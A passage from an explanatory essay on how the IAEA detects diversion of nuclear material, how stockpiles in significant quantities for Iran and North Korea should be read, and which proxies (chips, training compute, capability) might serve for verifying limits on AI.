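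The follow-up is necessary because diversion is presumably rare. Suppose that one plant in 1,000 diverts material in a given year, and that inspectors check all 1,000 with a 95% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. They would probably catch the diverter, but they would also raise about 50 alarms at plants that had diverted nothing. About one alarm in 50 would be real, so an inspectorate that accused a state after every alarm would nearly always be wrong.

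If inspectors cannot find an innocent explanation, the Director General must promptly tell the Board that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion. The agency does not need to show that anyone took material. A state can also trigger such a report by refusing to admit inspectors or blocking their equipment. By 1983 the Director General had made two such reports, both about agreements outside the NPT, and both cases were later resolved. Once the Board finds a violation, it can call on the state to correct it. It can also cut off assistance, ask for supplied material back and suspend the state's rights as a member.

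### Measuring powders and liquids

At a plant that handles powders or liquids, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF) after each full inventory:

MUF = opening stock + material received − material shipped or discarded − closing stock.

An honest operator with perfect instruments would always get zero, but in practice every figure in the sum has some error. The operator weighs a batch or measures its volume, takes a small sample, and has a laboratory analyse it, and each step can introduce a small error. Random errors partly cancel out over many batches, but systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, add up.

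Statisticians describe the combined effect of these errors by the standard deviation of the MUF, σ. If nobody has taken anything and the errors follow a bell curve, the MUF will be above 1.645σ in only 5% of accounting periods. An inspectorate that accepts 5% false alarms therefore sets its alarm at that level. If someone has removed an amount L, the likely values of the MUF shift upwards by L. For the MUF to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, L must be another 1.645σ above it, which gives

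L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ.

A loss of only one σ would set off the alarm about 26% of the time, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argues that the limit on false alarms is too strict. SAGSI set it in the 1970s, and Lyman notes that since the attacks of 11 September 2001 people have accepted many more false alarms at airports to prevent another attack. But an airport alarm usually leads to a bag search and a few minutes' delay, while one at a plutonium plant may stop production and cast suspicion on a government. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) add that operators who hear too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the system.

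Accepting more false alarms would also improve detection only modestly. If the IAEA accepted a 20% false-alarm rate, four times the present limit, it could lower the alarm level to 0.84σ, and the smallest loss it could detect 95% of the time would fall by a quarter, from 3.3σ to about 2.5σ. To detect much smaller losses, a plant has to reduce σ itself.

The calculation also requires inspectors to know σ. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that until the mid-1980s the data on measurement errors were often incomplete or poor, which left inspectors with few firm grounds to challenge an operator's figures. The IAEA later began to estimate these errors by measuring the same samples as the operator and comparing the results. An operator hiding a diversion would have reason to make its measurements look worse than they were, because a larger σ hides a larger loss.

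A dishonest operator could also falsify the accounts to bring the MUF close to zero. Inspectors guard against this by measuring some of the material themselves. They use the differences between their results and the operator's to estimate the total error in the operator's figures, and correct the MUF by that amount. To avoid detection, a state therefore has to keep both the MUF and these differences within the range of ordinary error.

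### Plants too large for their accounts

The greatest difficulty is at reprocessing plants, which chop up spent fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate the plutonium. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated the effect of a 1% measurement error at plants of three sizes, assuming that plutonium makes up 0.8% of the spent fuel and the operator accounts for it once a year.

| Spent fuel processed per year | σ at 1% error | Loss detectable with 95% probability | In significant quantities |
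|---|---|---|---|
| 30 t | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 1 |
| 100 t | 8 kg | 26 kg | 3 |
| 800 t | 64 kg | 211 kg | 26 |

Only the smallest of these plants meets the goal of detecting one SQ. At the largest plant, a loss would have to reach about five SQs to be detectable, even if measurements were five times as accurate.

The largest plant size, 800 t of spent fuel a year, is that of Rokkasho in northern Japan. In 1990 the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller calculated that a state would have to remove 246 kg of plutonium a year from Rokkasho, more than 30 SQs, before the annual accounts would reveal the loss with 95% probability. His figure is higher than the 211 kg in the table mainly because he assumed that the fuel contained more plutonium.

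Later figures are similar. Kuperman and colleagues report that in 2001 the IAEA still expected an error of about 1% at reprocessing plants. Shirley Johnson, who had led the agency's safeguards project at Rokkasho, wrote in 2009 that such an error would amount to 80 kg of plutonium a year. With a σ of 80 kg, the annual accounts would have only about a 6% chance of detecting the loss of a single SQ, barely higher than the chance of a false alarm. Johnson had earlier said that even an error of 0.7–0.8% would be too large to meet the one-SQ goal. At 0.7%, the detectable loss would still be about 184 kg, or 23 SQs.

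Rokkasho has not yet begun commercial operation, so these estimates remain untested there. In 1995 the plant was due to open around 2005, and by 2014 the planned date was 2016. In 2024 its owner postponed completion again, to the financial year ending in March 2027.

### What happened at Tokai

Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, has a smaller reprocessing plant and a factory that made fuel from plutonium. The factory opened in 1988, and its operator, PNC, soon noticed that plutonium powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures in which staff handled it. Material that stays in the equipment is called hold-up. PNC worked with the Los Alamos laboratory on a system to measure it without taking the gloveboxes apart, but the results were uncertain by about 15%.

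By 1994 the factory's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Because the uncertainty on this amount exceeded one SQ, the IAEA could not rule out a diversion, even though the missing plutonium was probably all in the gloveboxes. The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, and PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made it public in 1994. PNC then closed the factory, spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

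No one has shown that any plutonium left the factory, but the case shows how slowly a government and the IAEA can resolve an alarm even when they cooperate. The clean-up took more than two years after the dispute became public, compared with a goal of one month for detecting the loss of such material. Repeating an inaccurate measurement every month would not have shown the IAEA how much plutonium was in the gloveboxes.

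Tokai also had 100–150 kg of plutonium in scrap, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Much of it was impure, and available instruments could measure the worst of it only to within 10–50%. Even with a 10% error on 150 kg, a state could have removed about six SQs before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. In 1998 the IAEA announced that PNC would spend five years making the scrap more uniform so that it could be measured accurately.

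Japan acknowledged in January 2003 that the reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel was supposed to contain. That was about 25 SQs, and nearly 3% of all the plutonium processed there. A few months later the government said that 106 kg of this had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium, and 12 kg was stuck to pieces of fuel cladding. This left 59 kg, or about seven SQs, unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

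The original figure was also weak evidence of a loss. Reactor operators calculate how much plutonium is in their spent fuel instead of measuring it, and the Office of Technology Assessment notes that the calculations are inaccurate, particularly for boiling-water reactors. A 3% gap between a calculation and a measurement would not be surprising. But over 25 years, a gap of that size could have hidden enough plutonium for a small arsenal. Japan has since given up the plant, and its nuclear regulator approved a decommissioning plan in 2018.

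A similar problem arose at a plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache in France. When the plant closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. Workers had recovered 22 kg by October 2009, and the French atomic energy commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. The operator's estimate was therefore wrong by up to 31 kg, or nearly four SQs. The error concealed a surplus, which is still a problem because a state that underestimates its hold-up has plutonium that is missing from its records.

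### Watching what the accounts cannot measure

The IAEA has responded in part by accepting less ambitious goals. Until the mid-1980s, its accounting goal for a reprocessing plant was to detect the loss of 8 kg or 3.3% of the plutonium processed in a year, whichever was larger. At a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, the goal was therefore 264 kg, the loss that could be detected with a 1% measurement error. The agency later dropped this goal, and it does not appear in the revised inspection criteria of 1991. Lyman suggests that the agency may have dropped it to hide how large a loss the accounts could miss.

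The goals of up to five SQs at a few low-enriched uranium plants were easier to defend, because a state would still have to enrich or irradiate the material before it could make a weapon, whereas separated plutonium needs neither step.

Another answer is near-real-time accounting. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year handles about 150 kg a week. A 1% error on that is 1.5 kg, so a weekly balance could in principle reveal a sudden loss of about 5 kg. In practice, while the plant is running, its operators have to estimate the material inside tanks and pipes with less accurate instruments. Kuperman and colleagues report that one such system at Rokkasho had an error of 6%.

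Small, repeated losses are harder to find. If a plant's errors are random, the running total of its MUF drifts from zero slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of balances. A steady diversion pushes the total in one direction, so statisticians look for an unexplained trend. They first need a period without diversion to learn what is normal for the plant, and an operator could spoil that record by moving material in and out at random. One study from the 1980s estimated that the method could detect a sudden loss of about 17 kg at a large plant, or a gradual one of about 24 kg. Those amounts are far smaller than 200 kg but still equal two or three SQs.

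Inspectors can also make it harder to remove the plutonium. To take eight kilograms, a state would have to remove about 4,000 litres of solution near the start of the process, about 800 litres after the last stage of purification, but only 30–40 litres once the plant has concentrated it. The early solution is also intensely radioactive. Inspectors concentrate on the places where the plutonium is easiest to move, with cameras and seals on stores and instruments on tanks. They also check the plant's pipes against its design during construction, because radiation later makes much of the plant inaccessible. This is a large task, since more than 1,000 pipes and other lines pass through the shielding of a big plant.

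Keeping inspectors on site continuously, as the IAEA does at some larger plants, takes a lot of staff. The Office of Technology Assessment expected Rokkasho and the THORP plant at Sellafield in England to need about 45 inspectors each, when the IAEA had only about 200 inspectors and assistants in all. An on-site laboratory can save the weeks or months it takes to send samples to Austria for analysis. At Rokkasho, however, the IAEA shares the laboratory with the operator, and Kuperman and colleagues see a risk that the operator might tamper with the samples.

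Cameras, seals and continuous inspection clearly reduce the chance of an undetected diversion, but nobody can say by how much. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much they raise the odds of detection, so it could not give an overall detection probability for any plant that used them together with accounting, as nearly all did. The 6% figure for Rokkasho is too pessimistic as an estimate for the whole system, but there is no better number.

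An accident at THORP gave some indication of how such a system performs. In 2001, the plant's owner and Euratom, the European inspectorate, said that near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. A broken pipe later leaked 83 cubic metres of solution, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, into the plant. Nobody noticed anything for eight months, until the owner's safeguards staff found a discrepancy in March 2005, and it took another month to confirm the leak.

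The delay is more worrying because nobody was trying to hide the loss. But the accounts showed the leak before the plant's safety detectors did, several of which were broken. A thief would also have had to get the solution out of the building, past other safeguards that the leak didn't test. The accident is strong evidence that accounting at THORP was much slower than its owner had claimed, but it provides little evidence about whether a state could have taken the plutonium.

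### Whether inspectors met their goals

Because the IAEA cannot calculate its overall odds of detection, it has judged its work by whether inspectors completed the checks required at each facility. In 1983 it described meeting all its inspection goals at every facility as an eventual target, which implies that it was missing some of them. It still told its members every year that it was reasonable to conclude all safeguarded material had remained in peaceful use or was otherwise accounted for.

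Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* how the agency later graded its results. Inspectors fully attained the quantity goal at a facility if they met all the relevant criteria for every kind of material there. They partially attained it if they met only the criteria that covered the most likely ways of diverting material. They partially attained the timeliness goal if they completed the required checks in more than 70% of the relevant periods and if inventories and the follow-up of anomalies were not too late.

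According to the IAEA's confidential annual report for 2000, inspectors fully attained the quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material, and the timeliness goal at 85%. They fully attained the quantity goal at 93% of the 58 facilities with unirradiated direct-use material. The report also analysed each failure without naming the country or the plant.

By 2010 the agency had merged the two goals into a single result, and by 2015 it had stopped reporting results. The totals below are sums of the figures that Heinonen reproduces for different groups of states.

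| Type of facility | Quantity goal fully attained, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 158 of 182 | 178 of 194 | Not reported |
| Reprocessing plants | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 | Not reported |
| Enrichment plants | 6 of 9 | 11 of 14 | Not reported |
| Conversion and fuel plants | 34 of 38 | 41 of 52 | Not reported |
| Other facilities | 109 of 119 | 218 of 235 | Not reported |

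The columns for 2000 and 2010 are not strictly comparable, because the agency had changed its standards and how it combined the results. They still suggest that plants handling bulk material remained among the harder ones to inspect. In 2010 inspectors met their objectives at about 92% of power reactors but only 79% of conversion and fuel plants.

A high score also doesn't show that the agency could have detected a diversion. The inspection criteria list tasks, such as checking records, counting items and taking samples, and the agency negotiates the procedures with the state. Inspectors can complete every task at a reprocessing plant even if its accounts could not reveal the loss of several SQs. IAEA experts could therefore tell the Office of Technology Assessment that measurement problems had not kept the agency from attaining its goals, while critics replied that the goals themselves were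 not credible. A missed goal isn't evidence of diversion either, since the cause may only be a failed camera.

Heinonen still wants the IAEA to publish the results again, because without them member states cannot see how its inspections support its conclusions. The 2015 report lists the number of inspections and the days they took, and Heinonen complains that such reports have come to describe effort instead of performance. The IAEA must protect confidential information, and a list of weak points could help someone divert nuclear material, but it can publish success rates, and even reasons for failure, without identifying anyone, as it did in its report for 2000.

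### Judging a whole state

Heinonen attributes some of these changes to the shift from fixed criteria for each facility to integrated safeguards. There are good technical reasons to plan for a state as a whole. Sanborn, in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* issue that described the cylinder station, shows how a state could divert uranium while two plants both report a MUF of zero.

In Sanborn's example, one plant purifies uranium and ships it to another, which makes fuel. Inspectors check the first plant's inventory in April and the second's in September. In January the state takes uranium from the first plant. In February it secretly replaces it with the same amount from the second plant, which claims to have fed that uranium into production. The first plant's inventory is therefore complete in April. In June the state moves the uranium back to the second plant, so that plant's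 inventory is complete in September. The state can repeat this indefinitely, and the shortage never appears in either plant's accounts.

Inspectors could defeat the scheme by checking both inventories at the same time, or by monitoring what the second plant actually feeds into production. Monitoring works only if inspectors can tell the two plants' uranium apart, because otherwise the state could secretly substitute one for the other. Either way, they would have to plan for the two plants together.

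Measurement error remains a problem when several plants are assessed together, however. Suppose a state has four plants, each with measurements just accurate enough for inspectors to detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, and takes 2 kg from each. If the errors are independent, the combined accounts have twice the σ of a single plant, so a test on the total would detect the 8 kg loss only about half the time. In 1983 the IAEA considered such diversion unattractive because it would require many people at different sites to cooperate, and thought the inspections needed to rule it out would be politically unacceptable.

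The later steps on an acquisition path can improve the odds considerably. If inspectors had a 50% chance of noticing the removal of spent fuel, a 30% chance of finding the secret reprocessing and a 20% chance of finding the workshop that made the metal, and these chances were independent, their overall chance of detection would be

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 72%.

An agency with limited money could reasonably accept weaker checks at one plant if it had a good chance of catching the state at another step. But while it can calculate the odds of detection from a sample of cans, it can only guess at the odds of finding a hidden workshop. Kuperman and colleagues object to reducing checks at declared plants on this basis, since a state might also process the material in another country. Lyman reports that even the IAEA's director of safeguards had conceded that the additional protocol did not give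 the agency enough authority to be sure of finding every undeclared site.

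## How to read a stockpile expressed in significant quantities

The IAEA chose the significant quantity (SQ) for planning inspections, but governments and newspapers mostly use it to tell people how many bombs a state could build. In August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom began a process that could restore United Nations sanctions on Iran. Their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium (HEU) at "over 9 Significant Quantities" and gave the IAEA's definition in a footnote. Early in 2026, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran had claimed to have enough uranium to "make 11 nuclear bombs", according to Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, put the number at "as many as 10" and added that this did not mean Iran had a nuclear weapon,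 according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### Converting kilograms into bombs

All three were counting nearly the same uranium. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran provided and the past output of its plants.

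At 60% enrichment, one SQ of HEU is

25 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 41.7 kg of uranium.

Newspapers usually round this to 42 kg, which contains 42 × 0.60 = 25.2 kg of uranium-235. Iran's stock therefore comes to

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 SQs.

Rounding this figure down gives Grossi's ten, and rounding it up gives eleven. The Europeans were using the IAEA's previous total of 408.6 kg, or 9.8 SQs.

These weights are for the uranium alone. Iran keeps most of it as uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas that centrifuges enrich, and uranium makes up only about two-thirds of the weight of UF6. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2025), the three European governments wrote of "408.6 kg of UF6", which would literally be about 6.6 SQs. The Congressional Research Service, in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), mislabels the 440.9 kg in the same way. Both copied the IAEA's uranium weights correctly, so their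 conclusions still hold, but anyone who adjusted the figures for the fluorine would get the wrong answer.

A more serious mistake is to divide a weight of HEU by 25 kg without adjusting for its enrichment. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012) gives two examples. An Israeli general was reported as saying that 100 kg of uranium at 20% would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it further. That amount contains 20 kg of uranium-235, less than one SQ. The White House said that the 400 kg of HEU it had helped remove from other countries was enough for 16 bombs. At the average enrichment of 36% assumed in the paper, the true count was just under six SQs.

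Press reports often add a condition that isn't in the IAEA's definition. MalaysiaNow's *Iran expands stock of near-weapons grade uranium, IAEA reports no progress* says 42 kg of uranium at 60% is theoretically enough for a bomb "if enriched further". But uranium at 60% is already direct-use material. In *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) call it a common fallacy that Iran would need 90% uranium for a weapon. They think about 42 kg at 60% would be enough for a relatively compact device.

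The uranium might still make fewer bombs if it were used without further enrichment. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues prefer to count in effective kilograms, which give less weight to lower enrichments by multiplying the mass by the square of the enrichment. Iran's stock comes to 440.9 × 0.60² ≈ 159 effective kilograms, or about six times 25. The critical masses they quote, about 400 kg at 20% enrichment and 28 kg at 90%, support giving much less weight to lower enrichments. They describe critical mass as roughly inversely proportional to enrichment, but their figures are closer to an inverse square. Six is a reasonable alternative estimate for unsophisticated bombs made without further enrichment, though it is not the number of SQs.

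Despite these errors, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues defend the SQ as a public unit. Governments have agreed on it, it does not depend on guesses about each country's bomb designers, and officials can quote it without asking a weapons laboratory to clear a secret number. Those are good reasons to publish stockpile figures in SQs, provided the kilograms and enrichment appear beside them.

### The one-year "breakout" measure

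For low-enriched uranium, the count can badly mislead because it leaves out the time needed to enrich the material further. In February 2009 the Los Angeles Times reported that Iran had "enough nuclear fuel to build a bomb" if it expelled inspectors and refined its supply further. Physics Today pointed out in *IAEA report leads to press confusion over Iranian nuclear program* (2009) that the stock was 1,010 kg enriched to only 3.49%, and that Iran would have needed months of further work. Even if all of it was uranium, the stock held about 35 kg of uranium-235, less than half an SQ of low-enriched uranium. Soon afterwards, when asked on television whether Iran had enough fissile material for a bomb, Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior American officer, replied, "We think they do," according to *Can Iran make a bomb* (2009).

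American negotiators later used a measure called "breakout," the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Before the deal it was two to three months, according to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*.

Breakout time depends on how much uranium a state has, how enriched it already is, and how fast the state's centrifuges work. The deal limited all three. Iran could keep 300 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67%, which contains only about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts the amount for one bomb at roughly 25 kg of uranium enriched above 90%, so Iran could not have made a bomb from the permitted stock alone. It would also have had to enrich natural uranium, and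 the deal let it use only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

The Congressional Research Service calls breakout an unclassified "proxy measure" of Iran's capabilities. A State Department official told the Service that it was useful for putting numbers on what the negotiators wanted. It had a large gap as a forecast because it was based on Iran using its declared plants, and the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The deal's wider inspection rights were supposed to cover the risk of secret plants, but the one-year figure did not measure how well they covered it.

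The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* adds that breakout time ends when a state has enough gas for one bomb, which it would still have to turn into metal and build into a device. The association also thought it very unlikely that Iran would leave the NPT for a single untested weapon. Material for several would take longer to make and give other governments more time to respond. In 2015 American intelligence agencies estimated that the rest of the work on a weapon would also take about a year. Iran could do that work while enriching, so the estimate for a complete weapon was still one year.

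The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that breakout would take "probably less than one week". A rough calculation shows why. Albright and Burkhard estimated that 41.7 kg of uranium at 60% would yield about 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which by the standard formula takes about 60 separative work units. A small plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year could do that in four or five days once set up, but would need about 14 months if it started from natural uranium. Goldston, in a blog post for the Times of Israel, estimated that even a single group of 175 advanced centrifuges could make enough for a weapon every 25 days.

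This is why similar counts can describe very different situations. In 2015 the White House said that Iran had enough uranium for eight to ten bombs, and a decade later Grossi said ten. The 2015 stock was almost entirely low-enriched and would have taken months to yield the first bomb's worth of material, while the later one would have taken days.

### Iran's stock since June 2025

The IAEA also estimated how much uranium at lower enrichment levels Iran had as UF6 on 13 June 2025. The table assumes that each batch was enriched to the top of its range.

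| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 if just under 20%, 1.5 if exactly 20% |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Adding up the last column would not give a number of bombs. Because one SQ of low-enriched uranium can become about three of HEU, the 5% stock could yield roughly as much weapon material as the 60% stock, but only after far more enrichment. American intelligence officials wrote in November 2024 that Iran's uranium would be enough for "more than a dozen" weapons if enriched further. If such a total includes the lower grades, it is not comparable with Grossi's ten.

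Nobody outside Iran has been able to check any of these amounts since the bombing. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear material. By June 2026 the IAEA could not verify the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. It could still inspect the Bushehr power plant, which it last visited in September 2026, and monitor the other sites using commercial satellite images.

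The situation had not improved by the agency's report of 13 November. The agency had also become "increasingly concerned" about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of further attack, but reaffirmed its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed. The following week the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

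By early December 2026, inspectors had gone almost 18 months without access to material that they are supposed to check every month. The 440.9 kg that officials and newspapers still quote is therefore an estimate for one day in June 2025.

Grossi said in March 2026 that almost half of the 60% uranium, roughly 200 kg, had been stored in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there, according to The New Arab's *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan*. That amount is nearly five SQs. The tunnels appeared to have escaped serious damage in 2025, and satellite pictures showed regular traffic at an entrance before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March that the country's enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that there was no plan to recover it.

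Grossi believes that the stock is still in Iran, but it could have been moved within the country. On the day the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and three days later it said that it had. The Arms Control Association, in *The U.S. War on Iran*, concludes that Iran could have diverted some of it to an undeclared site. The agency cannot verify the stock, which is not evidence of diversion but does mean that Iran could now have access to ten SQs, five or some other number.

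Breakout time is even harder to estimate, because it also depends on working centrifuges, which nobody outside Iran can count. American and Iranian officials said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Yet in May the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that Iran was "a small number of weeks" from weapon-grade uranium, according to JNS's *Iran 'frighteningly close' to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says*. His estimate holds only if Iran can still reach both the uranium and enough centrifuges. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, which tracks the programme, judged it impossible to predict how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a small arsenal.

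### North Korea's "one or two" bombs

The count also depends on how much material each weapon needs, as American estimates for North Korea show. In December 1993 the New York Times reported that the CIA had told President Clinton there was a better than even chance that North Korea had developed one or two bombs. In July 1994 a defector claimed that it had five. William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, said that the United States took the claim seriously and that with "very advanced technology" North Korea could make five bombs from the plutonium it was thought to have.

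Cochran and Paine used Perry's remark to work out how much plutonium the Americans had assumed each bomb would need. The intelligence estimate was 8 to 9 kg of separated plutonium, so five bombs would contain only 1.6 to 1.8 kg each. The lower estimate of the number of bombs implied a simpler design, like the Nagasaki bomb. Another 28 kg was in spent fuel that North Korea had just removed from its reactor, and the US government said this could make four or five more bombs.

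| Plutonium assumed per bomb | Bombs from 8–9 kg | Bombs from 28 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg, the IAEA's SQ | 1 | 3 |
| 6.1 kg, the Nagasaki bomb | 1 | 4 |
| 4 kg, the US Department of Energy's figure | 2 | 7 |
| 1.7 kg, implied by Perry's five | about 5 | 16 |

The official "four or five" fits the amount of plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, with little or no allowance for losses. Using the SQ would give three. A reader who assumed the government was counting in SQs would have overestimated how much plutonium it believed was in the fuel.

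The weight of the plutonium was even less certain. North Korea admitted to reprocessing only 89 damaged fuel elements, which would have yielded about 100 g, or an eightieth of an SQ. IAEA inspections in 1992 showed that this was false but did not establish how much it had separated. American analysts reached 8 to 9 kg by assuming, on circumstantial evidence, that it had removed the reactor's whole core of about 8,000 elements in 1989. The gap between 100 g and 8 kg matters far more than any choice of bomb design. The estimate of "one or two bombs" therefore rested largely on a guess about what had happened during a shutdown of about 100 days.

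### From material to a weapon

A count of SQs measures how much material a state has, but not its ability to use it. Iran would first have to convert its UF6 into metal components, which the IAEA expects to take a fully prepared state one to three weeks. The area at Isfahan where Iran could produce uranium metal was damaged in June 2025, and the Congressional Research Service thinks Iran may lack enough experience with the process. When Iran converted 2.1 kg of its 60% enriched uranium to oxide in March 2022, 14% was lost or became scrap, according to Albright and Burkhard, who expected practice to reduce this share. The SQ already includes an allowance for such losses, so subtracting them from the stockpile would count them twice.

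Iran would also need a working device. IAEA reports have indicated that it does not yet have a viable design or a suitable detonation system. Estimates of the time to finish this work have varied more than estimates for making the material. In April 2022, a State Department official estimated about a year. In March 2023, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Congress that Iran needed "several months" to produce a weapon. Before the June 2025 attacks, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably make the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

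Fitting the device to a missile is harder still, and states usually carry out several nuclear tests to make a warhead small and reliable enough. Each test would use up some of the counted material. But Albright and Burkhard point out that an aircraft, a truck or a shipping container could carry a cruder bomb, and that Iran could instead explode one underground to show that it had the ability. The ability to make a missile warhead is therefore too strict a test of whether a stock is dangerous.

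Readers also cannot infer a government's intentions from the size of its stockpile. In an assessment published in 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, even though it had enough HEU for several. Grossi said in March 2026 that, at the time of the 2025 attacks, the IAEA had no information indicating a systematic programme to build one. In a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The stock still poses a risk, because a government can change its mind much faster than it can enrich uranium from scratch. Iran is also the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT to have produced uranium enriched to 60%, and the European governments saw no civilian justification for its stock.

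### When the amount becomes a political line

In April 2022 Albright and Burkhard warned that Iran was about to cross a "new dangerous, destabilizing threshold" by accumulating about 40 kg of 60% uranium. Iran had 33.2 kg in February and was making 0.149 kg a day, so they expected the stockpile to reach 40 kg on 6 April. Converting 2.1 kg to oxide delayed the expected date to 21 April. When the IAEA's figures for September showed enough 60% UF6 for one bomb, The News International's *Iran has enough uranium near weapons-grade for a bomb* called this "a milestone" in the collapse of the 2015 deal.

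The first full SQ is a sensible point at which to pay more attention, but Iran could do little more on the day it reached 41.7 kg of 60% enriched uranium than on the day before. If the SQ had been 3 kg of uranium-235, as Cochran and Paine wanted, Iran would have reached it with 5 kg of 60% enriched uranium, about eight months sooner at the same rate of production.

A published threshold also lets a state stop just below it, and gives the state a reason to make its counted stock look smaller. Albright and Burkhard suspected that Iran might be converting some of its uranium to oxide to make its stock of UF6 look smaller. A state can convert the oxide back into UF6 or directly into metal, so the conversion did little to reduce the danger. To avoid being misled, governments have to count the uranium in every chemical form.

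The European governments used the SQ more carefully in 2025. Their legal case for restoring sanctions was that Iran had broken its commitments under the 2015 deal, which limited its stock to 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67%. They cited the nine SQs to show how serious the breach was. Iran had broken the deal's limits in 2019, long before it had a single SQ of 60% uranium.

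## What could be counted for AI

The IAEA started from a clear prohibition and had to find a measurable stand-in for it. By contrast, no treaty bans any general-purpose AI system, and experts disagree about which systems would be dangerous enough to ban. If governments agreed to forbid systems above some level of ability, such as those able to design more capable successors, inspectors would want something to check before anyone finished building one.

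Fissile material works as a proxy because it is necessary, scarce and measurable, and what a given amount can do stays fairly constant. Three things might serve as a similar proxy for AI: chips, training compute and capability. Chips are the specialised processors on which developers build and run AI models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, the process of adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Capability is what the finished model can do, as shown by tests.

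| Property | AI chips | Training compute | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a dangerous system | Yes, in large numbers for now | Yes, but less of it each year | It is the danger itself |
| Scarce | The best chips are, gaming chips are not | As scarce as chips and time | No, because copies are nearly free |
| Measurable | By counting | From records, or by monitoring the run | By tests, with no agreed standard |
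| Stable in what a given amount can do | No | No | More so, if the tests stay valid |

### Chips, computation and capability

Chips are the easiest to count. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), and these need a lot of power and cooling. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control.

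That concentration may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and expects Chinese companies to learn to make equivalents. Less powerful chips are already widespread. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of 33 Nvidia H100s, which analysts often use as a common unit. Inspectors policing tens of AI chips would therefore have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled a hundred gaming processors.

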